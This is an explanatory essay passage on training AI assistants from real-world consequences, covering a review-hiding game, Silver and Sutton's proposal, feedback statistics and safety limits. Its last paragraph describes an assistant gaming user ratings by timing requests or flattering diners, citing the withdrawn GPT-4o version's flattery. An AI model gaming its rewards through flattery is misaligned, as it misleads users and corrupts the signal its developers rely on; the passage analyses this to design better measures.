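A developer could adapt the game to restaurants by hiding some of a noodle bar's reviews from one player. The votes would then favour summaries that made good use of the reviews. They wouldn't show whether the reviews were honest and up to date, because all five players' reviews would come from the same set. The game can check only a fact that the program already holds, so people still have to supply accurate documents.

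### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing a system's reward on measurements of what happens after it acts. They object that human raters usually judge an action before seeing its results, so a system can't discover a strategy that the raters underestimate. Under their proposal, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would choose the goal and could correct the system when the measurements didn't reflect it.

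Sometimes the measurement is a person's report. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is someone saying whether a cake tasted good. The same approach would suit the restaurant question, because the diner could report after the meal. It could also help with the question about cold water, because a swimmer could read a model's description, get in and report what was wrong with the description.

Such reports arrive slowly. A developer would need about 350 reports on each restaurant to tell one that pleases 70 per cent of its customers from one that pleases 60 per cent, by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level). A small noodle bar might change its cook before that many users of one assistant had eaten there. Separate estimates for people who like quiet and people who like crowds would need even more reports.

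Poor advice also harms the user, unlike a wrong answer in a mathematics exercise. The harm may be as small as a spoiled dinner, but a developer couldn't let an assistant experiment with advice on how long people should stay in freezing water.

The assistant could learn to game the reports too. It might ask for a rating while the diner is still pleased with the suggestion, or flatter the diner to get a better one, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did with its users. A developer could instead record whether the diner goes back to the restaurant within a month or so. This takes longer, but flattery is less likely to bring someone back to a place where they ate badly than to raise a rating.
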